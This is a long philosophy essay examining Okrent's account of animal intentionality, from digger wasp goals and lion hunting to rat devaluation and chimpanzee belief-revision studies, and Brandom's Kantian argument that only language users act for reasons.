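Barandiaran and Rama defend an alternative based only on how the organism works now. On their view, the heart's function is to pump because the lungs, the liver and the other organs need its pumping to keep going, and the heart needs them in turn. This mutual dependence also determines how fast the heart ought to beat.

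Okrent is closer to Barandiaran and Rama, because he too starts from how a living thing keeps itself going. The views differ over a hypothetical wasp, exactly like a normal one, that was assembled by a bolt of lightning. It would have no ancestors, so on the selected-effect view its organs would have no functions. On the self-maintenance view, they would have functions from the first moment, since each would already rely on the others. Okrent's formula gives no clear answer because it depends on what wasps of this kind typically do, and one would first have to decide whether a wasp without ancestors belongs to the kind.

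Stocking a nest is a harder case for the self-maintenance view. Wasps that stocked their nests left more descendants, so past selection easily explains what the stocking is for. But stocking takes effort and does nothing to maintain the mother's body. If purposes came only from maintaining her body, stocking the nest would have no purpose, which is absurd.

Barandiaran and Rama could reply that animals also maintain a web of interdependent ways of behaving, which sets its own standards. They also hold that for behaviour to have a goal, the animal must start acting in relation to the goal, adapt to disturbances, and either succeed, persist or give up in a way that makes sense. The digger wasp does well on all these criteria, and even Brockmann's five wasps that stopped searching could meet them. But neither these standards nor these criteria explain why the cricket should end up as food for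 grubs that the mother will never meet.

Okrent handles the case by counting reproduction as part of the intrinsic goal. This seems ad hoc unless he can explain why reproduction belongs to the pattern a wasp maintains. Perhaps his best answer is that the pattern extends beyond one life. It runs from egg to adult and back to egg, and a wasp that stocks a nest keeps that cycle going.

### Whether this is intentionality at all

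Okrent holds that agents at the lowest level have no states about anything, so he needs to explain why he calls that level a level of intentionality.

He can point out that goals share the odd features of aboutness. The wasp's behaviour aims at a stocked nest that may never exist, and it can go wrong. Its goal even depends, in a way, on how one describes the object. Suppose the cricket carries a parasite that will kill the grubs. The wasp drags in both, but only the cricket plays a part in how wasps reproduce, so her goal is only to stock the nest with a cricket. This parallels the lion that wants the meat but not the poison, except that the wasp needn't want anything.

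Functions have these features too. A bee's sting is for stinging even if the bee never uses it, and a heart can fail to pump. If the features were enough for intentionality, hearts and stings would have it, and hardly anyone thinks they do.

Okrent's best reply is that the wasp is an agent and the heart isn't. Okasha observes that one can usually restate the goal of a behaviour as the goal of the animal. A swallow's migration has the goal of reaching warmer places, and so does the swallow. Functions can't always be restated this way. So the wasp herself is directed at something, and an animal with desires would be directed at its ends in the same way, but would also have states that represent them.

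The reply works only if the directedness is the wasp's own. Kant would have denied that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, he thought that people must understand living things as purposeful, but that the purposes are only apparent and come from the limits of our minds. If so, the wasp's directedness is derived, like that of a shopping list. Okrent can answer that a lion which stops eating will starve whether or not anyone is watching. His account is weaker on the intrinsic goal, because if people merely chose to count reproduction as part of it, they would also be choosing what the stocking is for. He needs it to be a fact about wasps that their pattern of life runs from egg to egg.

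In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett raises a different doubt. He considers the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. One can say instead that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. This single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so the explanation doesn't need a goal. The behavior of the wasp in the popular story could be explained the same way, with two rules: if the cricket has moved, fetch it, and if it is at the entrance, go in and check. The behavior of the wasps Keijzer describes is harder to explain with such rules, because they get their prey inside in several ways that have little in common except the result.

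A critic could reply that a longer list of mechanisms would still leave out the goal. But Okrent doesn't think that goals compete with mechanisms. On his view, the mechanisms explain how the wasp moves, and her way of life settles what the movement is for. (He can dismiss the thermostat more quickly because it isn't alive, though the same condition will matter again for more capable machines.)

If this is right, the first level is directedness without aboutness, in that the wasp has a goal but no mental state about it. A reader could instead count instrumental rationality as the first level without weakening Okrent's argument. His account of the next level requires that animals can have goals without first having desires, because he later uses those goals to explain what a lion's desires are about.

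## Acting for reasons without language

A healthy heart pumps all the time, but a healthy lion doesn't always hunt. When she is sleepy or has just eaten, a buffalo can graze safely near her. Okrent argues in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* that something in the lion must differ between when she hunts and when she doesn't. He calls it her desire to catch the buffalo.

Wasps also change what they do, for example from digging to dragging, yet Okrent doesn't think they desire anything. On his view, lions differ from wasps in how they pursue their goals.

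### The lion and the wind

Suppose a hungry lion has to get close to a buffalo without it noticing her. If the buffalo is upwind, the wind carries her scent away from it, and crouching in high grass will probably hide her. If it is downwind, it can smell her however low she crouches, so she may circle round it instead, provided it hasn't noticed her yet. Okrent says that if she doesn't perceive the buffalo at all, nobody can predict how she will move.

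A lion's crouching depends on where she takes the buffalo to be, together with her desire to catch it. The buffalo's actual position isn't enough to explain her behavior, because she can be wrong about it. If she takes a downwind buffalo to be upwind, she will crouch in the grass, and the buffalo will smell her and run.

For Okrent, these explanations also determine what her mental states are about. Her desire gets its content from the goal it explains, catching the buffalo. A belief gets its content from the conditions under which the action would reach its goal, according to the review of *Rational Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Crouching works if the buffalo is upwind, so she believes it is upwind.

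Many other things must also be true for crouching to work. The ground has to hold her weight, for instance, and no hunter can shoot her first. It would be odd to say that she believes all this. Okrent says that she perceives the aspects of the situation that matter to whether and how she can hunt, which suggests a way to shorten the list. She crouches or circles depending on the wind, so the wind belongs in her belief. A hunter she hasn't noticed doesn't affect what she does, so he doesn't belong in it. Nor do compass directions, since she hunts the same way whether upwind is north or south.

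This method works only if we already know the goal. A lion might instead crouch to hide from a rival, and her crouching would then succeed under different conditions, so she would have a different belief. Okrent can identify the goal without mentioning her desires because he has already based goals on how lions stay alive. He also concludes that a lion's perceptions are mostly accurate, since she acts on them and has to succeed most of the time to survive.

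The lion that misjudges the wind has a reason of her own to crouch, because crouching would help if things were as she perceives them. But since crouching won't help, there is in fact no reason for her to do it. Okrent adds that she can act for a reason without recognising that she has one.

Human words may still describe her belief too precisely. Some philosophers object that we cannot say exactly what a dog believes when it chases a squirrel up a tree, because the word "squirrel" has associations for people, such as a kinship with rats, that it lacks for dogs. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, replies that experiments can show which things dogs tell apart, and that a longer description can then cancel the human associations. Okrent accepts some vagueness. He holds that language gives human beliefs their fine detail and that other species' beliefs are much less definite.

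### New conditions and corrected mistakes

Okrent's two marks of acting for reasons are flexibility in new conditions and the correction of mistakes as mistakes. The first goes beyond his formula for the wasp, which can't cover entirely new behaviour because it refers to what agents of a kind typically do. Suppose a lion is the first ever to meet a fence, and she drives a buffalo against it. This isn't typical lion behaviour, but it makes sense as a step towards eating, which is typical. According to the review, Okrent allows even the goal of a rational action to be unique, as long as it contributes to goals that are typical of the animal's kind.

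Correcting mistakes is not very distinctive, since Dennett's Skinnerian creatures also change their behaviour after a failure, without any grasp of what went wrong. Okrent's later book, *Nature and Normativity*, as Garson describes it, places such animals between simple organisms, which can't learn from their mistakes, and instrumentally rational animals. Only the rational animals can infer what things are like and what different actions would probably lead to, and only they have genuine beliefs and desires. This scheme has a place for Skinnerian creatures, which the five levels lacked. It also sets a stricter standard than correcting mistakes, since an animal that can infer the effects of an action can sometimes avoid a mistake it has never made.

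An observer also needs some way to tell a mistake from a change of aim. A lion that walks away from a buffalo may have lost track of it or lost interest. Hurley thinks the animal's inner workings alone can't settle which. A thermostat's adjustments, for example, don't determine whether it is wrong about one target or pursuing another. She suggests that mistakes become possible when flexible control occurs in a living body with evolved functions. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that the problem is just as hard for creatures that have concepts. Okrent's answer is similar, but he relies more on the lion's way of life than on its ancestry.

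### Rats and devalued food

One way to test for desires is to change what an animal wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill. Over several rounds, these rats ate fewer and fewer pellets compared with rats whose illness didn't follow the pellets. When the rats could later press the lever again, but without receiving pellets, those that had lost their appetite for the pellets pressed less than the others.

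No pellets came during the test, so the rats could not have learned from pressing the lever that it now produced something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are bad.

Let *p* be the chance that a press brings a pellet and *v* the value of a pellet to the rat. A rat that presses as a means to pellets gives pressing the value *p* × *v*. If *p* is 1 and the illness changes *v* from 1 to −1, the value of pressing also drops from 1 to −1, before the rat touches the lever again. A rat that presses out of habit has only a tendency to press, which earlier pellets strengthened. Illness after a meal doesn't weaken that tendency, so this rat should keep pressing.

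With enough training, rats can behave like the second rat. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that moderately trained rats respond to devaluation and overtrained rats don't. Later studies complicate this finding. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained groups of 11, 11 and 10 rats for 2, 8 and 16 days, respectively. Before the test, each rat spent an hour eating either ordinary chow or the food it had worked for. Eating the food it had worked for made that food less attractive. Only the rats trained for 8 days responded to this devaluation, so beginners' pressing may not depend on the value of the food either.

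In that study, a new reward became available about once a minute, however fast the rats pressed. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues instead rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed. These rats stayed sensitive to devaluation, and their sensitivity seemed to grow with training. Perhaps rats keep treating the lever as a means to food as long as they notice that more pressing brings more of it.

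Psychologists call a rat's pressing "goal-directed" when it depends on whether the rat now wants the food, but this kind of pressing corresponds to Okrent's instrumental rationality, not to his lowest level. The overtrained rat is closer to his lowest level, because its pressing normally gets it food whether or not it now wants it.

A rat might press a lever less once the food has lost its value simply because it associates the lever with food, without seeing the lever as a means of getting it. Some rats approach and handle a lever that only signals food, even though touching it does nothing to bring the food. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* found that after extended training, such rats also responded less to the lever when the food had lost its value.

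A further test helps rule this out. According to Hurley, rats press less when pressing no longer brings food, but they keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching stops the food from appearing. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson therefore require an intentional action to respond both to the value of the outcome and to whether the action brings it about. Pressing meets both requirements, though rats that have become ill after eating sugar oddly keep pressing for it until they have tasted it again. The rats in the original experiment may have met the value requirement because they were made ill several times, and so tasted the pellets again after first being ill.

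A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the rat has only a link between pressing and food, plus a current liking for the food. But on Okrent's account, a link that guides pressing and can be wrong about what pressing does is already a simple belief. The experiments can show that the rat has such a link, but not whether the link counts as a belief.

### Chimpanzees and changing evidence

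The rat experiments change the value of the goal. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues instead changed the evidence about where to find the goal. They ran their experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda.

A chimpanzee chose between two boxes, only one of which held food. In the first experiment, it might hear a rattle in one box and choose that box. The experimenter then let it look into the other box through a glass pane and choose again. On other trials, the chimpanzee saw the food first and heard the rattle second. In the second experiment, the weaker evidence was traces of food behind a box, and the stronger was the sound of a plastic capsule of peanuts. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces this description from the paper.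 It adds that on some trials the chimpanzees got only one choice, so they couldn't predict whether their first choice would count.

The chimpanzees switched more often when the weak evidence came first. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), reports that these two experiments tested 15 animals and found large differences between the conditions (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52). Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports that across all the experiments, the chimpanzees made rational choices two or three times as often as irrational ones.

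The chimpanzees weren't simply trusting their eyes over their ears, since they favored sight in one experiment and sound in the other. But they could have passed both by following a fixed ranking, with seeing food first, hearing a rattle second, and seeing traces of food third. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that one can revise a belief without really thinking about the evidence.

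The researchers therefore also tried undermining the evidence. A chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose the box it came from. The experimenter then showed that this box contained either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee seemed to see food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple, which could account for what the chimpanzee had seen, or a clear screen, which couldn't. According to the abstract, 22 chimpanzees took part, and they switched to the other box significantly more often when the evidence had been undermined (χ² = 16.27). The effect was about as strong for sounds as for sights.

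In the visual version, a chimpanzee may simply have been reacting to a picture where it had expected food. Its different responses to the stone and the leaf are harder to explain this way, since neither is food. To treat them differently, it apparently has to connect the stone with the earlier noise. It also changes its choice before opening a box and finding no food, so it has no failure to learn from on that trial. It could still have learned over many trials what usually follows a stone, and the published averages can't rule this out.

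Hanna Schleihauf goes further in ScienceAlert, taking the result as evidence that chimpanzees are aware of why they hold their beliefs. But a chimpanzee could pass by working out that a stone made the noise, which requires a belief about a box, not about its own beliefs. Okrent's second level requires no more than this. Monitoring one's own knowledge would matter more for self-interpretation.

The abstract also reports an experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence but had seen that the competitor did than when they had evidence and the competitor did not. This result is only just statistically significant (p = .043), so it is weaker evidence.

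### Reasons that work in only one context

A chimpanzee that weighs evidence about food might not be able to weigh evidence about anything else. Hurley argues that an animal can have its own reasons in one kind of situation and lack them in another with the same logical structure. She calls the situations in which it has them "islands of practical rationality".

Her main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee that the psychologist Sarah Boysen studied. Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of sweets and gave another chimpanzee whichever dish Sheba pointed to. Sheba got the other dish, so she should have pointed to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba already knew, from 1 to 4, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba chose the larger amount again.

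Hurley doubts that Sheba always knew what to do and just couldn't stop herself pointing at the bigger pile. Her reason is a later experiment that paired a dish of sweets with a numeral. If impulse were the problem, the sweets should have been hardest to resist when the alternative was only a numeral, yet three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they did with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, one because it favoured sweets and the other because it favoured numerals. Mixed results from five animals can't settle the question, and Hurley says that her argument needs only the possibility of such islands.

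People also reason better in some contexts than in others. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but 90 to 95 per cent of people get this wrong. They do much better when a rule of the same form is about meeting a requirement before taking a benefit, so that breaking it would be cheating. Hurley explains this by saying that people have general reasoning abilities that they don't always use. She takes what people say as evidence that they have these abilities, and she has no such evidence for animals.

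Instrumental rationality varies in extent, since one animal may act for reasons in more contexts than another, but there may be no single scale on which to measure it. Rats stop approaching food as soon as they have gone off it but don't notice when approaching stops working, while their lever pressing shows the opposite pattern. Neither behaviour is simply more flexible. Hurley therefore suggests that for some purposes it is better to study particular capacities than rationality as a whole.

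Okrent can still claim that there is a distinct level if he treats it as a minimum. An animal reaches it if, in at least one part of its life, it can try different means to the same end, use the same means for different ends, and correct its failures. Similarly, a child who can swim only in a warm, shallow pool can still swim, even if other children swim better. A minimum is enough for Okrent's claims about autonomy, which are about whether an animal could have the ability at all.

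Setting a minimum means that saying a rat acts for reasons describes an ability, since the same rat may press a lever for a reason one week and out of habit a month later. It also makes the level's lower boundary less clear. Some of the digger wasps that broke out of their routine may have had a very small island of their own, and Okrent's two marks don't determine how small an island can be.

### Whether the beliefs are only in the explanation

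On Okrent's account, beliefs and desires are whatever states play a certain role in explaining behaviour. The review compares this with Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The reviewer worries that Okrent's states may therefore exist only in people's explanations. Presumably only humans explain behaviour this way. If a lion's state is about the buffalo only because people can explain her behaviour by saying so, lions may have no beliefs, and humans may just have a habit of talking as if lions did.

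Okrent replies in a note to *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, using the earlier comparison with pleasant things. He argues that it is appropriate to explain his dog's behaviour by saying that it wants to play fetch, and that this would be true even if nobody had ever been around to say so. The state must be able to play a part in a good explanation, whether or not anyone gives one.

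The reviewer anticipates part of this, and objects that an explanation can be appropriate by some criterion without being true. The devaluation experiments help address this objection. Two rats with the same training can face the same lever, and one presses less because it no longer values the pellets. That difference is in the rats and would exist even if the experimenters had no word for desire. A biologist with other concepts would still have to mention something that changes with the food's value and affects pressing.

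The view that having beliefs always depends on an interpreter also leads to a regress. Interpreting involves having beliefs, so each interpreter would need another. (Garson makes a parallel point about goals, which can't all come from scientists' explanatory needs if Okrent is to explain those needs by appealing to goals.) One could stop the regress by saying that only speakers have beliefs without an interpreter, but the argument would then depend on a separate claim that reasons require language.

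This doesn't show that each belief is a separate item in the lion's brain. Hurley thinks it needn't be, because an explanation in terms of reasons can be true even if nothing in the brain has the same structure as the reasons. The reviewer would have liked Okrent to say more about why some creatures' behavior can properly be explained by reasons, which is a fair request. His two marks are the start of an answer, but they are a better account of when to attribute beliefs than of what beliefs are.

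### Returning a tennis ball

The review also objects that skilled responses seem to meet Okrent's standard without involving beliefs. A tennis player returning a ball has a goal, adapts to the ball and never plays exactly the same stroke twice. Yet her return is a quick bodily response, and she doesn't infer anything about her opponent's mind. Dancers similarly adjust to each other without working out what their partners believe and want.

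These examples count most directly against Okrent's claim in *Rational Animals*, quoted in the review, that if an action can succeed only when another agent is in some mental state, we have to assume that the first agent has inferred that state. His own example of a lion hiding from a buffalo makes this doubtful. Hiding works only if the buffalo doesn't perceive her, but she could be good at hiding without any idea that buffaloes perceive things. Okrent can drop the claim and keep the second level, which requires an animal to have beliefs but doesn't require it to attribute beliefs to others.

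In tennis, a ball that lands in the strip along the side of the court is out in singles but good in doubles, so a player who sees a ball heading there will let it go in singles and hit it in doubles. Her response depends on what she is trying to achieve and on where she takes the ball to be going, and if she misjudges a bounce, she can allow for it next time. By Okrent's rule for content, she believes that the ball will land in the strip, even if she has no time to think so in words.

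Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who want to explain basic skills without representational content, would resist this. They hold that an agent can become attuned to its surroundings through a history of interaction, without representing them in any particular way. Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues that this can't explain behaviour that is both purposive and flexible. Someone pouring a drink has to respond to how full the glass is and ignore how the drink smells, so an explanation has to include how the situation appears to her. This supports what Okrent says about tennis but not what he says about lions, because Zipoli Caiani is willing to accept Hutto and Myin's view that attributing content requires a suitable social and cultural setting.

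Parts of the stroke may well involve no belief. The player's wrist makes small corrections that don't depend on whether she is playing singles or doubles or whether she wants to win, and Okrent need not count these as acting for reasons. "Belief" may also be too strong a word for what guides the rest of the stroke. Hurley bases most of her case on perceptions and motor intentions, the aims that directly guide movement. If Okrent did the same, he could accept many of the review's claims about skill and still hold that the lion crouches for a reason.

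## The argument that only speakers can act for reasons

Brandom could accept every experimental finding about rats and chimpanzees. A rat presses a lever less once its food has lost its appeal, and people explain this by saying that it no longer has a reason to press. On Brandom's view, the reason comes from the people giving the explanation. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent traces this view back to Kant and reconstructs an argument for it that he also finds in Sellars and Davidson.

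Kant held that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its own idea of a law. A cup falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of that law. A driver who stops at a red light knows the rule and stops because she accepts it.

As Okrent reads him, Kant also denied that goals could provide genuine reasons. If someone wants milk, she ought to look in the fridge, but this "ought" lapses when she stops wanting milk, and whether she wants it is just a fact about her psychology. Kant thought that a genuine reason must come from a principle that binds every agent, whatever that agent wants. His principle was that people should act only on maxims that could be universal laws. Hegel objected that this is too abstract to guide anyone, since a great many principles could be universal laws. Later Kantians looked for more definite principles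 in the norms of a community. In Okrent's example, his teenage daughter provokes him and he treats her lovingly anyway. His reason may be that he is her parent and that parents ought to treat their children lovingly.

### The seven steps

Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent's intentional states are those that can play an essential part in rational explanations of its actions.
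2. The part that a state plays in these explanations determines its content.
3. Rational explanations appeal to the agent's practical rationality, and an agent is practically rational if and only if it acts because of norms that it acknowledges and conclusions that it infers from them.
4. An agent can acknowledge a norm if and only if it can make the norm explicit to itself.
5. Making a norm explicit takes language.
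6. So no agent without language is practically rational (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. So no agent without language has original intentionality (from 1, 2 and 6).

Okrent accepts the first two steps. His account of the lion relies on them, since it identifies her desire by the goal that the desire explains. Okrent says Kant could not have used the argument, because Kant seems to have thought that mental states are about things by their own nature, regardless of what they help to explain. Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 but thinks that lions have beliefs has to reject step 3, 4 or 5.

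A shorter argument for the same conclusion fails. Brandom writes in *Making It Explicit* that actions are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, and that to offer a reason is to make an assertion. These claims imply that a creature unable to make assertions could not understand anyone, including itself, as acting, but they don't imply that nobody acts where nobody can make assertions. Nicholas Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, complains that Brandom repeatedly treats the conditions for ascribing a state as the conditions for being in it. Okrent is more charitable, because he thinks steps 3 and 4 supply what the short argument lacks. If a reason explains an act only when the agent gave itself that reason, it is never appropriate to explain what a dog does by its reasons.

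### Norms, acknowledgement and words

Step 3 is attractive because people often fail to do what they have reason to do. A driver who stops at a red light does so because she accepts the rule. The rule by itself can't explain why she stops, since other drivers are subject to it and drive on.

Okrent says something similar about the lion, even describing her perception of the buffalo as an "acknowledgement" of how things are. So he and Brandom agree that something in the agent has to come between the world and the action. Okrent thinks the lion needs only a desire and a view of her situation, but Brandom thinks she would also have to accept some norm that makes this situation a reason to crouch.

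A Kantian can say that without the norm, the lion's desire and perception merely cause her to crouch, as damp causes iron to rust. Okrent can answer that the lion also ought to crouch, given her needs and how she sees things, whereas iron has no needs. The Kantian will reply that she does what she ought to do, but not *because* she ought to. The real disagreement seems to be that Okrent thinks a lion can have a reason without recognising that she has one, while Brandom thinks that a reason the agent can't recognise isn't the agent's own.

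Step 4 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an agent must state the norm to itself each time, which hardly anyone does. Griffin points out that very experienced hunters are often amazingly inarticulate about what they are doing. On the weak reading, the agent only has to be able to state the norm. Griffin thinks this is Brandom's view and calls it "regulism in principle" (regulism is the view that all norms are explicit rules). He objects that skill at giving reasons for a performance is quite different from skill at the performance. Brandom could answer that even an inarticulate hunter can say that he went left because the tracks did, and can defend this if someone doubts it. But this shows only that hunters have both skills, not that skill at hunting requires skill at giving reasons.

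Step 5 also has critics. In a game of hide-and-seek, a child who knows where another is hiding points to the place while a third is looking for him. Griffin counts the pointing as an assertion made without language. He seems right that the child makes a claim, since she could be pointing to the wrong place. But she is indicating where someone is, and it is hard to see how she could point to a norm about what anyone ought to do. Step 5 is therefore harder to reject than the two steps before it.

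### Davidson and the concept of belief

In a separate argument, as Allen summarises it, Davidson claims that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, and that it can't have that concept unless it can interpret language. This argument doesn't depend on norms of action.

Davidson supported the first claim with an example in a 1982 essay. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty. Davidson thinks the man can be surprised only if he is aware that his belief was false, and for this he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be false. Davidson's second claim is that people get this idea from interpreting speech. If a friend points at a whale and says "What a big fish!", the listener has to decide whether she has a false belief about whales or uses the word "fish" unusually, and he can't do this without distinguishing what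 she believes from what is true.

The first claim seems too strong. If a lion reaches the high grass and the buffalo isn't there, she has to notice this and look elsewhere. That takes a new belief about the buffalo, but not a belief about her old belief. Davidson could reply that she has only moved from one state to another, without correcting anything. Okrent invites this reply when he says that rational animals respond to their mistakes *as mistakes*, which sounds as if the lion needs the idea of a mistake. He could more safely say that she changes what she does because it isn't getting her the buffalo.

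Critics also doubt the second claim. Griffin says that animals often deceive, sometimes in ways that suggest they recognise what others believe. But this evidence is mixed, since one study he cites is titled *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*. Okrent doesn't need to settle the matter, because if the lion can have beliefs without the concept of belief, she can have them whether or not that concept requires language.

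Allen thinks scientists shouldn't let such arguments decide in advance which animals have intentionality. He compares the question to early research on gold. People first identified gold by its colour, hardness and weight, but defining it by those properties before comparing many samples would have been a mistake, because the comparisons led to a better account based on atomic structure. Similarly, he would treat language as one of several proposed marks of intentionality and find out which of them leads to a useful theory. This is good advice for classifying animals, but it doesn't answer Brandom's question about whose reasons they are.

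Okrent treats Davidson's argument as essentially the same as Brandom's. But Okrent's reply starts from a problem about rules, so it doesn't address the example of the coin.

### A rule cannot apply itself

The problem comes from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. He had taken the instruction to mean what we would mean by "add 2 up to 1000, and then add 4". The teacher can give him a second rule for applying the first, but the pupil may apply that one oddly too.

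Suppose an agent acts for a reason only if it consults a rule and accepts it. To apply rule R₁ in one way rather than another, the agent needs a reason, so it must consult a second rule, R₂. To apply R₂ it needs R₃, and so on, so it never acts. Okrent concludes that agents must do some things for reasons that they don't represent to themselves.

Brandom agrees, and uses the same regress in his own book. The regress refutes step 4 on the strong reading, but the weak reading is harder to refute. A speaker who only has to be *able* to state a rule can apply R₁ first and state R₂ later if someone asks. She may never run out of further rules to state, but this is no worse than never running out of numbers to count. So the regress shows that some norms must be implicit in what people do, but not that a creature that can't state any norms can act for reasons.

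Both sides therefore need an account of how there can be norms that nobody has stated.

### From uniform behaviour to mutual correction

Okrent rejects the suggestion that a norm is just what everyone in a group does. On that view, "blue" is the right answer when someone asks about the colour of a clear sky because people around here say "blue". Okrent argues that someone can be a parent, and so fall under the norms for parents, while treating his children badly. Someone else can do everything that parents ought to do, but not for the reason that she is a parent. A community can even have ideals that hardly anyone lives up to.

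Regular behaviour also fails to pick out a single norm. The post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) calls this the gerrymandering objection and credits its best-known statement to Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Any finite series of performances fits infinitely many norms. Suppose a pupil has written 2, 4, 6 and 8. He may be following the rule that the *n*th number is 2*n*, but the same four numbers fit

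2*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

for any value of *c*, because the second part is zero when *n* is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The fifth number is then 10 + 24*c*, which is 10 if *c* is 0 and 34 if *c* is 1. Whatever the pupil writes next, some rule of this kind fits all five numbers. If his norm were simply a pattern in what he has done, he could never make a mistake.

Sellars and his followers suggest that training makes the difference. A teacher who can state a rule can train a pupil who can't, and the pupil then acts as he does because of the rule, though only the teacher has it in mind. This may describe how children learn to talk, but it can't explain how the first rules arose, because there must have been a time when nobody could state a rule.

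Brandom, developing another suggestion of Sellars's, answers that members of a group can assess one another before any of them can say what the standard is. Imagine a speechless band that drinks upstream and washes downstream. If anyone washes upstream, the others shove her. By shoving her they treat what she did as incorrect, and on Brandom's view this makes it incorrect. On Okrent's account, a member begins to follow the norm when she washes downstream because of how the others respond, and she is a full member once she also shoves people who wash upstream. Much later, the band may develop sentences of the form "if … then", and someone may say that if you want to wash, you should go downstream. Until then, on this view, the rule itself cannot be anyone's reason and the band lacks original intentionality.

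This solves the problem about bad parents, since a norm can apply to someone who breaks it as long as others respond to the breach. Whether it solves the problem of gerrymandering is less clear. The band has delivered only a finite number of shoves, and these fit infinitely many other norms, including one against washing upstream while others are watching. Brandom could answer that the norm depends on what the members object to when they shove. But as *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* observes, he has to identify their attitudes without assuming that the attitudes already have content.

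### Punishments that fail

To establish a norm, a shove has to affect behaviour in general, so it is natural to think of it as a punishment. Okrent then asks what punishment is. He quotes a passage from *Making It Explicit* in which Brandom mentions the behaviourist answer, that a reward is any response that positively reinforces a piece of behaviour and a punishment is any response that negatively reinforces it. Brandom neither accepts nor rejects this answer.

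On the behaviourist definition, a shove is a punishment if the member of the band who receives it is less likely to wash upstream afterwards than before, and a reward if she is more likely to. Suppose one member enjoys rough play and washes upstream more often after every shove. Most people would say that the others are trying to punish her and failing. The definition implies that they are rewarding her, and so treating what she does as correct.

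Another member might respond to the shoves by washing upstream only at night. The shoves produced this behavior, so it is in line with how the band has trained her, and the same would be true of anything else she did after them. If she gets another shove, that shove also results from the band's past training, so it is just as correct as her washing. Okrent concludes that on this definition nobody can break a rule, which means that there are no rules.

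He compares this with a problem for theories on which a thought is about whatever causes it. On a dark night, a cow may cause someone to think "horse". These theories imply that the thought is about horses and also about cows in the dark, so it is true of the cow.

A behaviourist could improve the definition by counting a response as a punishment if it *usually* makes some kind of behaviour less frequent. Shoving would then be a punishment even for the member who enjoys it, and she could break the rule. Okrent doesn't consider this version. The new definition allows for mistakes by individuals, but still not for a whole group trying to discourage something and failing. It also doesn't explain why shoves usually work, and the obvious explanation is that most animals try to avoid being hurt.

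Okrent has a more general objection to the behaviourist answer. Psychologists largely gave up behaviourism because they couldn't explain the behaviour of complex animals without appealing to beliefs and desires; reinforcement alone wasn't enough. A Kantian can't appeal to beliefs and desires, because on the Kantian view speechless animals don't have any.

Brandom also suggests that rewards and punishments consist of special rights and obligations. The band might punish someone who washes upstream by taking away her right to sit near the fire. But she has lost that right only if the others now treat her sitting there as incorrect. They could shove her, which brings back the question of what makes a shove a punishment, or take away yet another right. Okrent compares the suggestion to an unredeemed bank draft.

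His own answer is that reward and punishment depend on goals. An agent is rewarded if it gets something it wants or, if it is a simpler organism, needs. It is punished if it gets something it wants to avoid. Neither depends on what the agent does afterwards. Someone may try to punish the lover of rough play, fail because he is wrong about what she likes, and still have treated what she did as incorrect. So both the washer and the person who shoves her can make mistakes.

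### How much the reply proves

Okrent's reply amounts to a chain in which each item requires the next:

acting on a stated rule → unstated norms → mutual assessment → reward and punishment → goals

If every link holds, nothing can follow a stated rule unless it also has goals. This is a good argument for part of his claim about dependence, because it explains why a being without goals could not make assertions. Its assertions would have to be correct or incorrect by the standards of some group, and nobody could reward or punish it for getting them wrong.

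However, the chain leads to goals, not to reasons. On Okrent's account a wasp has goals but no beliefs or desires, and in principle a creature that only had needs could be rewarded and punished. The member who does the shoving may need more. If he can have false beliefs about what another member wants, as in Okrent's example, he has beliefs about her mind, which is more than instrumental rationality requires. But for the argument it would be enough that he shoves her in order to stop her washing there, since he can fail to do that without any view about what she likes. Whether even this requires him to have reasons of his own is the question that came up earlier with the hypothetical biting ants. Okrent says in passing that language must involve a fair amount of instrumental rationality, but he leaves the argument for "another time".

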